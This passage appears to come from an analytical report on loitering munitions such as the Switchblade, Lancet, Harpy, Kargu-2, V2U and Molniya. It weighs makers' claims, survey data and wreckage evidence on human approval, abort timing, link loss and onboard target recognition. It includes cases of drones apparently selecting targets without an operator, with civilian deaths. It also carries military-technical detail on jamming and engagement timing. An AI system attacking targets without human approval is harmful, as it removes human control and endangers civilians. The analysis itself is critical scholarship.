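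AeroVironment calls an abort a "wave-off". According to the 2020 announcement, an operator who sees non-combatants near the target can abort "at any time", then attack the same target or another one. GlobalSecurity's *Switchblade* reproduces the US Army's January 2022 requirements for a weapon of the 300's class. They include a wave-off four seconds before impact, after which the warhead must disarm automatically, and a command with which the operator can destroy the weapon in flight. The copy has lost the sign that showed whether four seconds was the latest or the earliest permissible moment for a wave-off.

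At the 300's dash speed of about 160 km/h, four seconds is roughly 180 metres. Under the same requirements, an operator must be able to recognise people from 250 metres by day in clear weather. A Switchblade at full speed covers the 70 metres between those distances in about a second and a half. The real camera may well be better than the minimum, and operators can study the scene from orbit before they attack. But an operator who notices only during the dive that the figure is a child has very little time to react. The requirement also covers only recognising a person, which is much easier than telling which side that person is on.

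Both the wave-off and the destruct command travel over the radio link. Young told Osborn that a Switchblade needs no GPS once it has locked on, but added, "It does need a radio link." He was admitting a weakness in a product he sells, so the remark deserves some trust. It is unclear which part of the flight he meant. The operator needs the link to see and choose a target, but a weapon that steers by its own camera might be able to finish the last seconds without it. The Army requires a link that resists jamming, but its requirements include no rule for what the weapon should do if the link fails. AeroVironment doesn't publish one either, although it advertises new radios in almost every document about the latest models.

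### Target recognition on the newer Switchblades

The documents from 2020 to 2025 describe lock-on in much the same way, but in 2025 AeroVironment began to advertise software that finds targets. According to its *Switchblade 600 Block 2* (2025) datasheet, the new version has automatic target recognition and can "autonomously detect and classify" moving or still vehicles, aircraft and ships. In April 2026, the company's product page for the Block 2 also listed "personnel". By June, the page had replaced the list with "static and moving threats".

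Including people matters more than including the other categories, because a tank is nearly always a military object, whereas a human shape on an infrared camera may be a soldier, a farmer or a soldier trying to surrender. The page does not claim that the software can tell them apart, so the operator has to do it, if the weapon waits for one.

AeroVironment's wording does not show whether it does. The April page used "Automatic Target Recognition" in one paragraph and "Aided Target Recognition" in another for what appears to be the same feature. The company's Switchblade 400 datasheet uses "automatic", while its *Switchblade 400* web page uses "aided". Young seems to separate the terms. In Defense Daily's paraphrase, the new processor provides automatic target recognition, and aided target recognition "when operators are in the loop". This would imply that the automatic kind is for when operators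 are not in the loop. But the company's own pages do not keep to the distinction, and it may come from the reporter.

The descriptions of what the software does also vary. Most say that it detects and classifies, which leaves the decision to a person. The April page says the weapon can "detect, classify, and engage" while "reducing operator workload". Young told Osborn that AeroVironment was working on recognition software for use in an area "where you know you should be seeing targets". He said the system can identify targets there and "do the endgame targeting for you". "Endgame" could mean only the final steering, but in context he seems to be describing something closer to a Harpy that uses images, in which a person chooses the area and the software chooses the object inside it.

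Young spoke of future work a month after the datasheet had listed the software as a feature, but other statements suggest that the software was already shipping. Overt Defense's *AUSA 2025* (2025) reports a company representative as saying that a few militaries had the Block 2 in service and that it could perform automatic target recognition. In February 2026 the US Army placed its first order for the new generation, worth $186 million and including the smaller 300 (AeroVironment, *AV Receives $186 Million U.S. Army Delivery Order for Next-Generation Switchblade Systems*, 2026). EDR Magazine's *AV receives $51 Million U.S. Army order for Switchblade 600 loitering munitions* reports a further order and says that more than 20 brigade combat teams have received the 600 since 2025, but it does not separate older weapons from new ones. Recognition software has thus reached soldiers or soon will,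 though the orders do not show whether it may start an attack.

The software can enlarge the area searched even if a person approves every strike. AeroVironment claims in its datasheet that the Switchblade 400 recognises targets at 5.5 km with its daylight camera and 1.4 km with its infrared camera. The area within 5.5 km of the weapon is about fifteen times the area within 1.4 km. A unit that can rely on the longer range can therefore search far more land in the same 15 minutes, with the same endurance and the same boundary on the map.

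### "The technology … pretty much exists today"

In January 2023, well before these versions appeared, AeroVironment's chief executive, Wahid Nawabi, told the Associated Press that the technology for "a fully autonomous mission with Switchblade" pretty much existed already. He said that taking the human out of the decision still required a change of policy, which he estimated was three years away. *Drone advances in Ukraine could bring dawn of killer robots*, the report as carried by My9NJ, also states that the Switchblade 600 of that time needed a person to choose the target over live video.

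Nawabi was selling the weapon, and it suited him to present policy as the only obstacle. The technology may exist but fail too often to be usable, and the same report describes disagreement over whether recognition software is reliable enough to spare civilians. Still, if Nawabi was right, the need for human approval depended on software and rules, unlike endurance, which depends on the battery and which no order can change. According to the report, Western manufacturers thought Ukraine could make its semi-autonomous drones fully independent "without a great deal of trouble".

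The three years after that interview ended in January 2026. By then AeroVironment was advertising the recognition software, and in June 2026 the US president ordered the update of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons. So the forecast looks fairly accurate on the technology, but AeroVironment has not announced a Switchblade that attacks without approval. Nawabi told Breaking Defense (2024) that the company was aiming for complete autonomy from the start of a mission to the end. Such openness can be selective. In the same article, Nawabi described a kit that lets another of the company's drones navigate by terrain when GPS fails, but declined to say whether the Switchblade had anything similar.

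### The Lancet after the link breaks

Zala, the Russian company that makes the Lancet, has said more than IAI or AeroVironment about what happens when a weapon loses its communication links. At a naval show in June 2026, it described the Lancet's IRRA system, which combines hardware and software to recognise and follow targets. Lenta (2026), a Russian news site, reported the statement, citing the state news agency TASS. IRRA marks possible targets, and once the operator confirms one, it locks on and follows the object by itself. If the links then break, the Lancet can still complete the attack. Zala added that the system shortens reaction time and reduces the crew's workload.

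According to Zala, the Lancet's software proposes targets, but a person confirms the particular object before the weapon locks on. Losing the link afterwards does not change who chose the target. Lenta's headline that the Lancet completes an attack "even without human participation" is therefore true only of the last stretch. This is terminal guidance, like the Switchblade's pixel tracking.

The operator still loses the power to abort when the link breaks. This matters more the earlier the operator confirms the target. A weapon flying at a hypothetical 110 km/h would take more than a minute and a half to cover three kilometres, so if the operator confirmed from that distance, a bus could pull up beside the target before the weapon arrived. Zala does not say at what distance the system can lock on.

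It is also unclear what the Lancet does if the link fails before anyone has confirmed a target. Zala promised only that it would complete attacks an operator had approved. In Lenta's looser paraphrase, IRRA gives the Lancet an "autonomous mode" for use under jamming. If the weapon attacks a target that the software has marked but no one has confirmed, that is an autonomous engagement. Zala's statement does not cover this case, or the case in which a Lancet loses its confirmed target and locks on to another.

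Zala also did not explain whether units can switch off the confirmation step, which objects IRRA marks, how often it marks the wrong ones, or how many Lancets at the front carry it. The statement gives no search area. In a later report, Lenta describes the Lancet as part of a "reconnaissance and strike complex". If another aircraft has already found the target, the Lancet may need to search very little.

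That report, from August 2026, repeats the Telegram channel Voyennaya Khronika's interpretation of a strike video in which the recognition display is visible. The channel suggests that the Lancet gathers several features of the target in turn and then classifies it as suitable for attack, but offers this as a guess based on the detection distance and "indirect signs". Even if the guess is right, it describes only how the software labels the target, and the operator might have confirmed the target before or after that.

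The Associated Press reported in 2023 that Russian officials were already presenting the Lancet as capable of full autonomy, and called Russia's claims about AI weapons unproven. Three years later the Lancet's maker, Zala, described a weapon that waits for confirmation. The officials may have been exaggerating, or Zala may have been describing only one of several modes. Zala's account is the better guide to the system it describes, because it is more detailed and more modest even though the company has an interest in making impressive claims. The electronics in recovered Lancets provide a separate check.

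### SkyStriker, Orbiter 1K and Warmate

The makers of some other weapons advertise a capability that goes beyond the use they describe. In a mild example, Elbit calls its SkyStriker "fully autonomous" but says it is limited to targets that an operator designates.

Aeronautics, the Israeli maker of the Orbiter 1K, has promoted it as able to scan a given area by itself and to find and destroy a moving or stationary target there. Read literally, this describes an autonomous engagement. However, the claim is about what the weapon can do, and an operator can also fly the mission through the camera. The advertisement is therefore not evidence that any customer has used the Orbiter 1K to select targets autonomously.

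The Associated Press reported that a person picks the Polish Warmate's target on live video and software completes the attack, as with the Switchblade 600. The report does not discuss the larger Warmate 2 separately. WB Group's claim that one operator can control up to ten Warmates is hard to reconcile with that practice. If all ten found something at once and the operator spent thirty seconds on each picture, the last munition would wait four and a half minutes, and weapons of this size have limited flight time. The operator could hurry, let some targets go, or leave more of the choice to the software. WB Group's figure is the number of munitions the control system can handle, which may be more than one person can properly supervise.

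### How far to trust the makers

Published endurance and range figures are best taken as results for good weather. The Army's 2022 requirement is for 15 minutes of flight in winds below 10 knots and without rain, conditions found on few battlefields.

Makers' claims about autonomy are less dependable, and can either overstate or understate it. AeroVironment may have presented unfinished software as a feature in 2025, while a company under criticism has reason to play autonomy down. After a UN report suggested that Turkish Kargu-2 drones had attacked by themselves in Libya, a spokesman for their maker, STM, told the Associated Press that the weapon cannot attack until the operator tells it to. That may be true, but STM had good reason to say so even if it wasn't. A maker has the same incentive to write "man in the loop" in a brochure whose readers include export officials.

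A maker's promise of human control also depends on how much control it has over its customers. AeroVironment can design an arming step into the Switchblade, but it does not supervise the soldiers who use it, and the manufacturers themselves thought a determined army could remove the human choice without much difficulty. An advertised approval step therefore shows how the maker expects customers to use the weapon, but is weaker evidence of how they actually use it.

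The silence about lost links has ordinary explanations. AeroVironment's datasheets carry a notice that they contain only general information and no technical data under American export controls. A maker whose weapon aborts safely when it loses contact also has a military reason not to say so, because disclosure would encourage the enemy to buy more jammers. Zala's openness fits this reading, since a promise that jamming will not save the target helps sell the weapon.

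## Catalogues that compare many systems

Three surveys published between 2017 and 2023 allow comparisons that one maker's brochure can't, such as whether nine hours in the air is unusual or whether rival makers mean the same thing by "autonomous". SIPRI covered 381 military systems of all kinds in 2017, Kayser described ten weapons in 2021, and Watts and Bode catalogued 24 loitering munitions in April 2023. All three surveys are out of date, because makers have since changed their figures and begun to sell recognition software that the surveys treated as rare or experimental.

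### How Watts and Bode chose their 24 weapons

Bode and Watts explain in the report accompanying the catalogue that they wanted to cover established and newer producers, as well as weapons that armies had used in combat. They picked eight Israeli types, four American types, and twelve from Australia, Britain, China, Poland, Russia, South Korea, Taiwan and Turkey, and left out weapons used by non-state groups. Some of the 24 never entered service. Britain's Fire Shadow was cancelled, and the American Battlehawk and South Korean Devil Killer apparently found too few buyers.

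The weapons were chosen by hand and well-known ones are overrepresented, so a result such as "14 of 24" does not estimate a share of the world's loitering munitions.

Watts and Bode used brochures, government releases, press reports, earlier catalogues and social media posts. They preferred manufacturers and ministries as sources where they could, which protects against rumour but makes the catalogue depend more on sellers. Native speakers helped with the Chinese and Russian material. Watts and Bode had not watched tests or used the weapons, and they call their entries indicative rather than definite. They also drew on SIPRI and Kayser, so agreement among the three surveys is not independent confirmation.

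### What the 24 entries show about people and AI

In a June 2023 summary on the ICRC's blog, Bode and Watts write that 14 of the 24 weapons have "anti-personnel target profiles". In the full report, 14 is the number of weapons that can carry a fragmentation warhead, which scatters metal fragments and is meant for use against people. Because a warhead does not determine what a weapon's sensors detect, this number does not show that any of the 14 can recognise a person.

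The 14 weapons on the warhead list also differ from the 13 that the authors class as mainly anti-personnel. Taiwan's Fire Cardinal is in that class but not on the warhead list, while the list includes the Lancet-3 and Hero-120, which they class as anti-armour. They label the Polish Warmate anti-armour in one table and anti-personnel in the catalogue. Such labels are necessarily imprecise when one airframe can carry several warheads.

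The summary also reports that makers advertise 18 of the 24 systems for use in populated areas. This finding concerns marketing, but it matters for any argument that these weapons are safe because their users keep them away from civilians.

Bode and Watts found references to AI for only two weapons, the Lancet-3 and the Kargu-2, a small Turkish munition with rotors. They separately list at least eight that makers or others describe as having target or object recognition software: the Alpagu, Devil Killer, Drone 40, Fire Cardinal, Kargu-2, KUB-BLA and both Switchblades. The Lancet-3 is not on the second list, so either the "AI" in its publicity meant something other than target recognition, or Bode and Watts applied the two labels inconsistently.

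The evidence for the eight systems is uneven. For the Switchblade 300, it includes a datasheet line about giving the operator video and coordinates for "feature/object recognition", which could equally describe recognition by the operator. Bode and Watts say they could not verify the claims about recognition software.

The finding about AI reflected only what manufacturers publicized in early 2023, and it no longer describes the market. AeroVironment now advertises automatic target recognition on its newer Switchblades. Novichkov (2025) reported in *Dubai Airshow 2025* that Zala had added software for automatic detection, identification and tracking to the export version of its Lancet system. The software is in the scout drone that accompanies the munitions, so a catalogue with one entry per munition could easily miss it, even though the scout may do most of the searching. By June 2026 Zala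 was also describing recognition software for the Lancet itself.

### SIPRI's survey and Kayser's ten examples

SIPRI's *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017) surveyed the functions that armed forces had already automated in the air, on land and at sea, concentrating on twelve large arms-producing countries. SIPRI tried to find three independent sources for each system and graded the reliability of what it found. Of the 381 systems it catalogued, 175 were armed, and at least 154 used autonomy in some part of finding, tracking or attacking targets.

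SIPRI identified only four loitering munitions in service that could find, track and attack a target by themselves after launch, all of them Israeli: the Harpy, Harpy NG, Harop and Orbiter 1K. SIPRI thought that when a weapon also had an operator-controlled mode, users kept the autonomous mode for attacks on air defences. The Harop's place in this group is doubtful, because SIPRI relied on trade publications and a reference website for its modes, while IAI's own documents describe a weapon with only a camera and an operator.

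The number is also low because SIPRI counted only weapons that could loiter for more than 30 minutes, which excluded the Switchblade, and mostly left out guided missiles. Many of the small weapons that Watts and Bode later catalogued would not have met the 30-minute threshold.

SIPRI also recorded past projects that a list of current products would miss. Germany, Britain and the United States had all begun work on loitering munitions that could attack autonomously, but none of the projects got beyond research and development. Cost and technical problems played a part, but SIPRI names controversy over autonomous targeting as a key reason. The US Air Force was reportedly reluctant to have a weapon it could not control at all times. If so, it kept a limit on autonomy by declining to buy such a weapon, a decision that would not appear in any record of strikes.

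Two of SIPRI's technical findings are out of date. In 2017 it reported that only robotic sentry guns used recognition software to detect people, and that machine learning for target recognition was not yet used outside the laboratory. STM, which makes the Kargu-2, was advertising "deep learning algorithms" before March 2021, and in April 2026 AeroVironment listed "personnel" among the things the Switchblade 600 Block 2 could detect and classify.

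Kayser worked with the Dutch peace organisation PAX, whose *Where to draw the line* (2017) had already described a trend towards autonomy. Four of Kayser's ten examples are loitering munitions: the Drone 40, Mini Harpy, KUB and Kargu. Kayser saw weapons becoming able to operate over larger areas, for longer, against more types of target and in larger groups, and expected further small steps rather than one decisive moment.

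Kayser picked the ten examples to illustrate a trend, so they cannot measure it, and the makers' figures only partly support it. Endurance has grown within several product lines: from 15 minutes to 20 for the Switchblade 300, from 40 to 50 for the Switchblade 600, and from about six and a half hours to nine for the Harpy. But IAI has cut its figure for the Mini Harpy, one of Kayser's examples, from two hours to one. The oldest design flies for hours while many newer ones fly for minutes, so a typical loitering munition sold today may well search for less time than one sold in the 1990s. Today's munitions are, however, far more numerous and attack far more kinds of target.

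### Six weapons side by side

The table starts from the catalogue and its accompanying report and adds newer figures where manufacturers have published them. For the Kargu-2, it gives the span that Bode and Watts report for anti-personnel types as a group.

| Weapon | Range | Endurance | Who sets the area | Target classes | Human approval | Advertised autonomous attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
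| Harpy | 200 km (older IAI figure) | 9 h | Crew, before launch | Radars | None after launch | Yes |
| Harop | 200 km (older IAI figure) | 9 h | Crew, before launch; operator can redirect | Air defences, vehicles, boats, command posts | Operator chooses on video | Unclear; newer IAI texts have the operator supervising |
| Lancet-3 | 40 km; newer export 51E, 45 km | 40 min; 51E, 50 min | Crew, often with a scout drone | Vehicles, artillery, ships, people | Operator confirms before lock-on, according to Zala | Trade press says yes; Zala describes finishing approved attacks |
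| Switchblade 300 | 10 km; Block 20, 30 km | 15 min; Block 20, 20 min | Launching unit | People, light vehicles | Operator chooses on video | No |
| Switchblade 600 | 40 km; Block 2, 60 km, or 100 km with a second ground station | 40 min; Block 2, 50 min | Launching unit | Armoured vehicles; Block 2 also advertised against ships and aircraft | Operator chooses on video | Recognition software on Block 2, but no announced attack without approval |
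| Kargu-2 | 5–50 km (group span) | 15 min–6 h (group span) | Operator | People, light vehicles | Operator, according to STM | "Autonomous and manual modes" before March 2021; STM now stresses the operator |

The ranges do not all measure the same thing. For the Harop, and perhaps the Harpy, 200 km is probably the reach of the radio link, while a small battery-powered weapon may run out of energy before it flies out of radio range. The approval column is based almost entirely on manufacturers' statements.

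A compiler using STM's text would also have written a different Kargu-2 entry before the UN report on Libya than after it, even if the weapon had not changed.

Army Recognition's *Lancet-3 loitering munition kamikaze drone Russia data fact sheet* describes the Lancet-3 as "autonomously finding and hitting a target". The Institute for Science and International Security's *Russian Lancet-3 Kamikaze Drone Filled with Foreign Parts* reports that the weapon has a crew of two, is controlled by an operator on the ground, and has a camera for identifying targets. The institute's description fits Zala's 2026 account better, but both descriptions could be true if the weapon has more than one mode.

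### From range to area

A weapon with a range of *r* can in principle reach any point in a circle of area π*r*². The Lancet-3's 40 km range gives a circle of about 5,000 square kilometres, roughly twice the size of Luxembourg. The Harop's 200 km range gives about 126,000 square kilometres, slightly less than the area of England. Because five times the range gives 25 times the area, modest improvements in range can sound alarming when expressed as area.

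These areas are upper limits and give little indication of where a weapon searches. Much of the circle usually lies on the user's own side of the front line. If a crew launches from 10 km behind a straight front line, only about 1,700 of the 5,000 square kilometres are beyond it.

Limited search time reduces the area much further. Suppose a Lancet has ten minutes to search at 80 km/h, and its operator can recognise a vehicle up to one kilometre away on either side (a hypothetical figure). It would fly about 13 km in that time and could search one strip of about 27 square kilometres anywhere within reach, or about half a per cent of the full circle.

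Even the ceiling may be too low in two cases. The Harpy can probably fly much farther than its published 200 km, and a moving launcher shifts the area that any munition can reach. Bode and Watts describe work on launching the Switchblade, Warmate, Alpagu and Chinese CH-901 from aircraft. An official at Kratos, an American company that tested a Switchblade launch from one of its drones, said this extended the weapon's useful range "by orders of magnitude". The munition's endurance would not change, but it could spend more of it searching.

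### The Lancet's loiter time

Estimating the Lancet-3's loiter time requires its cruising speed, because the flight to the search area uses up part of its endurance. Many pages give a speed of 80 to 110 km/h without specifying which figure is the cruising speed. The Greek military website Red Star lists 80 km/h as the cruising speed and 110 km/h as the maximum, with an endurance of 40 minutes. Army Technology's *Lancet Loitering Munition System, Russia* gives the same endurance, but the figures in such profiles probably all come from Zala.

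At 80 km/h a Lancet-3 takes 15 minutes to reach an area 20 km away, which leaves 25 minutes to search. At 30 km it has 17 and a half minutes left, and at its full range of 40 km it has ten, before any allowance for wind or cold. Faster flight drains the battery sooner, so ten minutes is a better estimate for 40 km than the 18 minutes obtained by assuming top speed on the way out and the same battery life.

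The newer 51E has an endurance of 50 minutes, 25 per cent more than the older weapon. Novichkov does not give its cruising speed, but if the two fly equally fast, the 51E would have 20 minutes left to search at 40 km, twice as long as the older weapon, and about 16 minutes at its maximum range of 45 km. The other new export type, the 52E, has an endurance of 30 minutes and at the same speed would have less than four minutes left at its maximum range of 35 km.

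Novichkov writes that the new versions "nearly doubled" their flight time. A rise from 40 minutes to 50 is not nearly double, so Novichkov must be comparing them with an earlier export model that had a shorter flight time than the one published for the Lancet-3. A catalogue that copied the phrase without the figures would greatly overstate the change.

### Whether loitering weakens human judgement

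Bode and Watts argue that longer range and endurance reduce human control. They quote Article 36, which holds that a larger area and a longer duration of "independent operation" make a weapon less predictable. The person who launches the weapon knows less about what it will encounter, and more time passes between their decision and the strike.

Simple arithmetic supports them for a weapon that attacks without approval. If objects that match the target profile but are not lawful targets appear at a steady rate of one per 100 square kilometres every ten hours, a weapon searching 10 square kilometres for half an hour would meet 0.005 of them on average, or one every 200 missions. A weapon searching 100 square kilometres for seven hours would meet 0.7 on average, and would have about an even chance of meeting at least one. The rate is invented, but at any steady rate the expected number grows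 with area multiplied by time. A Harpy crew can reduce that number only before launch.

If an operator must approve each target, a wrong object in the area leads to a wrong strike only if the operator also makes a mistake. An operator who rejects nine out of ten wrong targets would cut the 0.7 to 0.07. One argument against Bode and Watts is that loitering helps the operator catch these errors. Bode and Watts themselves cite Dan Gettinger and Arthur Holland Michel, who wrote an influential early study of these weapons. Gettinger and Michel argue that time over the battlefield lets soldiers decide "when and what to strike", and that it may help them tell combatants from civilians better than they could with mortars, rockets or small missiles. A mortar crew cannot call back a shell if a civilian enters the target area, but most of the 24 weapons reportedly have an abort function.

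Bode and Watts answer that loitering munitions bring "more generalized decision-making in targeting" and leave it uncertain where the strike will happen. This is a good argument against a weapon that chooses a target from a category such as "radars", but a much weaker one against a weapon whose operator has watched a particular tank for five minutes, since choosing that tank is a more specific decision than firing a mortar at a map reference.

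Their argument also treats range and endurance together, although the two can affect an operator in opposite ways. At a fixed distance, more endurance gives the operator more time to look. The operator of a 51E at 40 km has 20 minutes, where a Lancet-3 operator had ten. Flying farther uses up that time and strains the radio link the operator needs to see the picture and to abort. A Switchblade 300 Block 20 at its full 30 km has about two minutes left, hardly enough to watch a house and see who comes out. For a weapon with an operator, long range with a short loiter time is therefore worse than long endurance at short range.

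Extra loiter time helps only if operators use it to look, which is hard for one person supervising several weapons. A reader commenting on the blog post by Bode and Watts points out that most loitering munitions cannot land again, so an operator who finds nothing has to waste an expensive weapon and may prefer to attack a doubtful target. Recoverable munitions reduce this temptation, which would be strongest in the last minutes of battery life, however long the flight had been.

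Comparing loitering munitions to mortars is also difficult because a commander who would never shell a crowded street might send a loitering munition there, since the operator can look first and abort. Strikes near civilians could then become more frequent, even if each were carried out with more care than mortar fire. This is a realistic possibility because 18 of the 24 weapons are sold for use in populated areas.

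The claim that longer endurance reduces human control is thus convincing for the Harpy and any other weapon that attacks without human approval. For the Harop, Switchblade and Lancet as their makers describe them, it is unproven and may be wrong. The three surveys compare designs and advertisements. Settling the question would require records of how long operators watched before they attacked and how often they called off an attack.

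## What recovered wreckage shows about onboard target recognition

Wreckage is one of the few sources on these weapons that their makers do not control. Most of the published finds come from Ukraine. *Inside the institution where Ukraine races to counter Russia's evolving drones* (Laichter, 2026) describes a laboratory under the Ukrainian Defence Ministry that reverse-engineers crashed Russian drones. The staff record a drone's basic features, take it apart, map its internal systems, trace the parts to their manufacturers and try to reconstruct what each one did. In October 2026 they were examining a magnetic sensor from a Geran, the Russian version of the Shahed-136. They suspected that it kept the drone on course when jamming blocked satellite navigation, but they were still investigating and did not know whether Russia could fit it to many drones.

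### From a part to its use

A fast processor in the wreckage shows that the weapon could have run recognition software. Stored software and images are stronger evidence, because somebody must have loaded them for a purpose. Neither kind of evidence shows which mode the weapon used on its last flight, since an operator may have steered it by hand until it crashed.

| What investigators find | What it supports | What it leaves open |
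|---|---|---|
| Camera | The weapon could transmit or analyse pictures | Whether a person or software used them |
| Processor fast enough for recognition software | Such software could run on board | Whether anyone installed it |
| Stored images of terrain | Somebody meant the weapon to navigate by image | Whether it also looked for targets |
| Recognition software with target classes | Somebody meant the weapon to detect those objects | Whether a detection alerted an operator or started an attack |
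| No antenna or other link | Nobody could approve or stop the attack after launch | Whether the weapon chose its target or flew to one that a person had entered |

A missing radio link is the most informative of these findings about human approval, because it rules out remote approval during flight. A camera is the easiest to over-interpret. Laichter saw an ordinary shop camera from a Russian drone dating from late 2022. *'Very difficult to defeat'* (Moroziuk, 2026) reports that Russia now also mounts cameras on long-range attack drones and connects the drones by mesh networks, in which they relay radio signals for one another, so a camera in such a wreck may mean that a person was watching.

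The sample is also skewed, because a weapon that works as intended destroys itself, so investigators mostly study the ones that failed, crashed or were brought down by air defences. A single wreck may also be an experiment. In a brief on the Geran, CSIS (2026) describes a wreck from November 2023 with a mobile-phone modem in a printed box taped to its tail fin. The modem was a workshop improvisation, so the wreck was not typical of the rest of the fleet.

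### Lancet

Findings from recovered Lancets provide only a limited check on Zala's claims. In July 2026, Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian radio specialist known as "Flash" who advises the Defence Ministry, said that Ukrainians had long seen the Lancet with "some systems and AI elements", according to NV's *Russia adding AI to Molniya drones, Shahed integration next*. That could mean software that proposes targets, or software that only follows a target the operator has picked. The Institute for Science and International Security, which examined the foreign parts in the Lancet-3, described the weapon as operator-controlled.

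Both findings fit Zala's account, in which the software marks objects and the operator confirms one. They fit equally well with a Lancet that attacks unconfirmed targets, because the same camera and processor could do either. To test Zala's account, investigators would have to read the software of an intact Lancet and see whether it can start a dive without confirmation, and the result would apply only to that version.

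### What Ukrainian intelligence reported about the V2U

The V2U is a small propeller-driven loitering munition that Russian crews launch from a catapult. Ukraine's military intelligence directorate, the HUR, first noticed it at a public event in Kazan in September 2024 and released a description on 9 June 2025. Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025) reports that it was unclear which company developed it, so there is no manufacturer's brochure to compare with the wreckage.

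The HUR's main claim is that the V2U has the "ability to autonomously search for and select targets using artificial intelligence" (quoted in Hubina, 2025, *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone*). If this is right, the V2U can engage targets autonomously much as the Harpy does, but using camera images instead of radar signals.

The HUR was more cautious about how the drone navigates. According to Interfax-Ukraine, it wrote that the V2U "presumably" uses computer vision, comparing its camera images with stored ones. It added that the drone's single satellite-navigation receiver probably meant Russia had stopped relying on satellite navigation because of Ukrainian jamming.

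The difference in confidence is odd because stored images and a downward-facing range sensor are fairly direct evidence of how a drone navigates, while a processor that can run recognition software is only indirect evidence that it picks its own targets. The HUR may have read the target software and kept the details secret, or it may have inferred the ability from the processor, which would make the claim much weaker than it sounds.

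Some accounts put more weight on the stored images. UNITED24 Media reported that the drive full of visual data was "potentially" enough for the drone to classify and select targets without a person. Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s new V2U AI drone hunts Ukraine’s best weapons* describes the V2U as scanning for matches to preloaded pictures of tanks, rocket launchers, artillery and air defences. But pictures of the ground alone could fill a large drive. Recognition software built on neural networks normally stores what it has learned as numbers, so it doesn't need stored pictures of targets.

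Calibre Defence's *Russia’s V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine*, by the analyst Sam Cranny-Evans, concludes that the V2U's hardware could support autonomous attacks if the developers had trained the software well, but that it was unclear what they had trained it to attack. Cranny-Evans thought the software could readily recognise armoured vehicles and howitzers, because little else looks like them. But both armies also travel to the front in civilian cars, which software could hardly identify as military unless it saw uniformed soldiers get in.

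### How far and how long the V2U can search

According to Euromaidan Press, the V2U can fly for up to an hour at 60 km/h. That would leave it up to half an hour to search an area 30 km away and no time to search one 60 km away, unless it searched along the way. Long War Journal reports that Beskrestnov's range estimates run from 40 to 80 km. Flying 80 km at 60 km/h would take an hour and twenty minutes, so either one of the figures is wrong or they describe different versions. Long War Journal also mentions a petrol-driven variant with a range of at least 100 km.

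None of these figures gives a search area. If the drone searches, as the HUR claims, someone must either set a boundary for it or decide not to. An intact drive might contain that boundary, which would be valuable evidence of a limit operators had actually set for a mission.

### Deployment of the V2U and the Velykyi Burluk attack

The first known combat use of the V2U was in the Sumy region in February 2025. By mid-May, Beskrestnov was reporting 30 to 50 flights a day in three areas of the front, which he thought were training the software. Calibre Defence accepts this explanation, provided the Russians recover the drones or get the data back another way. The V2U has a mobile-phone link that could carry such data.

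An operator can also fly the V2U by video over the same link, so neither its wreckage nor most reports of its strikes show whether a person chose the target.

In late May 2025 Beskrestnov described an attack by seven V2Us on the village of Velykyi Burluk in the Kharkiv region. The drones formed a circle overhead, then dived towards vehicles near a postal depot and people at a market. Long War Journal suggests that the software may have been unable to tell civilian from military targets, or that its developers may have programmed it to treat civilian vehicles as legitimate targets. Both explanations apply only if the software selected the targets. An operator could also have picked the market over the video link, which would be a different and arguably worse failure.

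The circling suggests that the V2U can wait over an area as a loitering munition does. According to Espreso, Beskrestnov explains that V2Us fly in groups of seven or eight, watch one another by camera and begin evasive manoeuvres if one disappears. This is evidence that they fly in formation automatically, but it doesn't show who selects the target.

### Whether anyone has confirmed the V2U's autonomy

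Photographs of recovered V2Us support what the HUR said about the hardware, but the claim that the drone chooses its own targets has no comparable support. Long War Journal called the weapon a significant step "if these reports are true". Both Long War Journal and Calibre Defence rely on the HUR and Beskrestnov. Euromaidan Press adds the views of a Canadian drone expert who goes by "Roy".

Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) appeared a week before the HUR's release. More than a year later, Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation, still stated that armies had so far used machine vision at scale only to lock on to targets that an operator had chosen. This is hard to reconcile with dozens of V2Us a day choosing their own targets in the spring of 2025. Perhaps operators flew most of them by hand, or the software only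 steered the last part of the dive. Fifty drones a day may also be too few to count as "at scale" in this war. Beskrestnov told NV that Ukraine shoots down 30,000 Molniyas, another Russian type, every month.

### Navigation by image, terminal guidance and choice of target

The Molniya is a cheap fixed-wing drone with a range of 50 to 60 km. The Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN (2026) covered it and the Geran series in *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ*, a Ukrainian study of Russian long-range weapons published in November. The study distinguishes several functions that news reports tend to group together as AI.

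American Tomahawk cruise missiles already navigated by image in the 1980s. The unit that does this on a Russian cruise missile weighs about 20 kg, but a computer the size of a credit card can now do the same job. The study attributes image navigation to the Geran-4, the Geran-5 and the Molniya. Image navigation makes a weapon much harder to jam, but the weapon may still fly to a point that a person entered before launch.

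Computers of similar power can also handle terminal guidance, including onto moving targets. Kohanets reports in *Russian Molniya Drones Add Machine-Vision Tracking, Boosting Range and Overcoming Signal Loss* that Russia had fitted this to Molniyas by October 2025. Beskrestnov had seen it working in intercepted footage. Those drones were transmitting pictures, so an operator could presumably see and choose the target.

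The study describes a more powerful but still commercially available computer for weapons that detect and classify targets by themselves. In theory, a person then confirms what the software has found. The study argues that a fully autonomous attack is only one step further and needs no new hardware or software. If so, laboratory examination may not distinguish a drone that waits for confirmation from one that does not, unless one of them has no radio.

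The study also argues that even a 25 per cent error rate would not matter much, because Russia can send so many weapons. That is true if an army only counts the targets it hits, but sending more weapons with the same error rate also exposes people on the ground to more wrong strikes.

### The Molniya wreckage from Zaporizhzhia

In July 2026 Beskrestnov told NV that the Russians had begun using AI on ordinary Molniyas all along the front and that these drones had no antennas, control channels or satellite navigation. His figure of 30,000 a month seems to cover all Molniyas, so it doesn't show how many had the software.

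On 6 July a Molniya exploded near a petrol station in the city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. The New York Times investigated the attack, and Meduza sets out the reasons why Ukrainian investigators think that no operator was in control:

- The drones had video cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator.
- The drone that killed the three people was flying in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting radio signals.
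- Investigators found small AI computers inside.
- The computer was unencrypted, so experts could view terrain images for navigation and examine code that, they said, showed which kinds of target the drone had been trained to attack.

Katola (2026), in *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three*, also stresses that the object-recognition code was readable. This evidence is better than anything published on the V2U. Because the drone had no radio, nobody could have approved or aborted the attack after launch. An operator could control a drone without an antenna through a fibre-optic cable, but Meduza mentions no cable.

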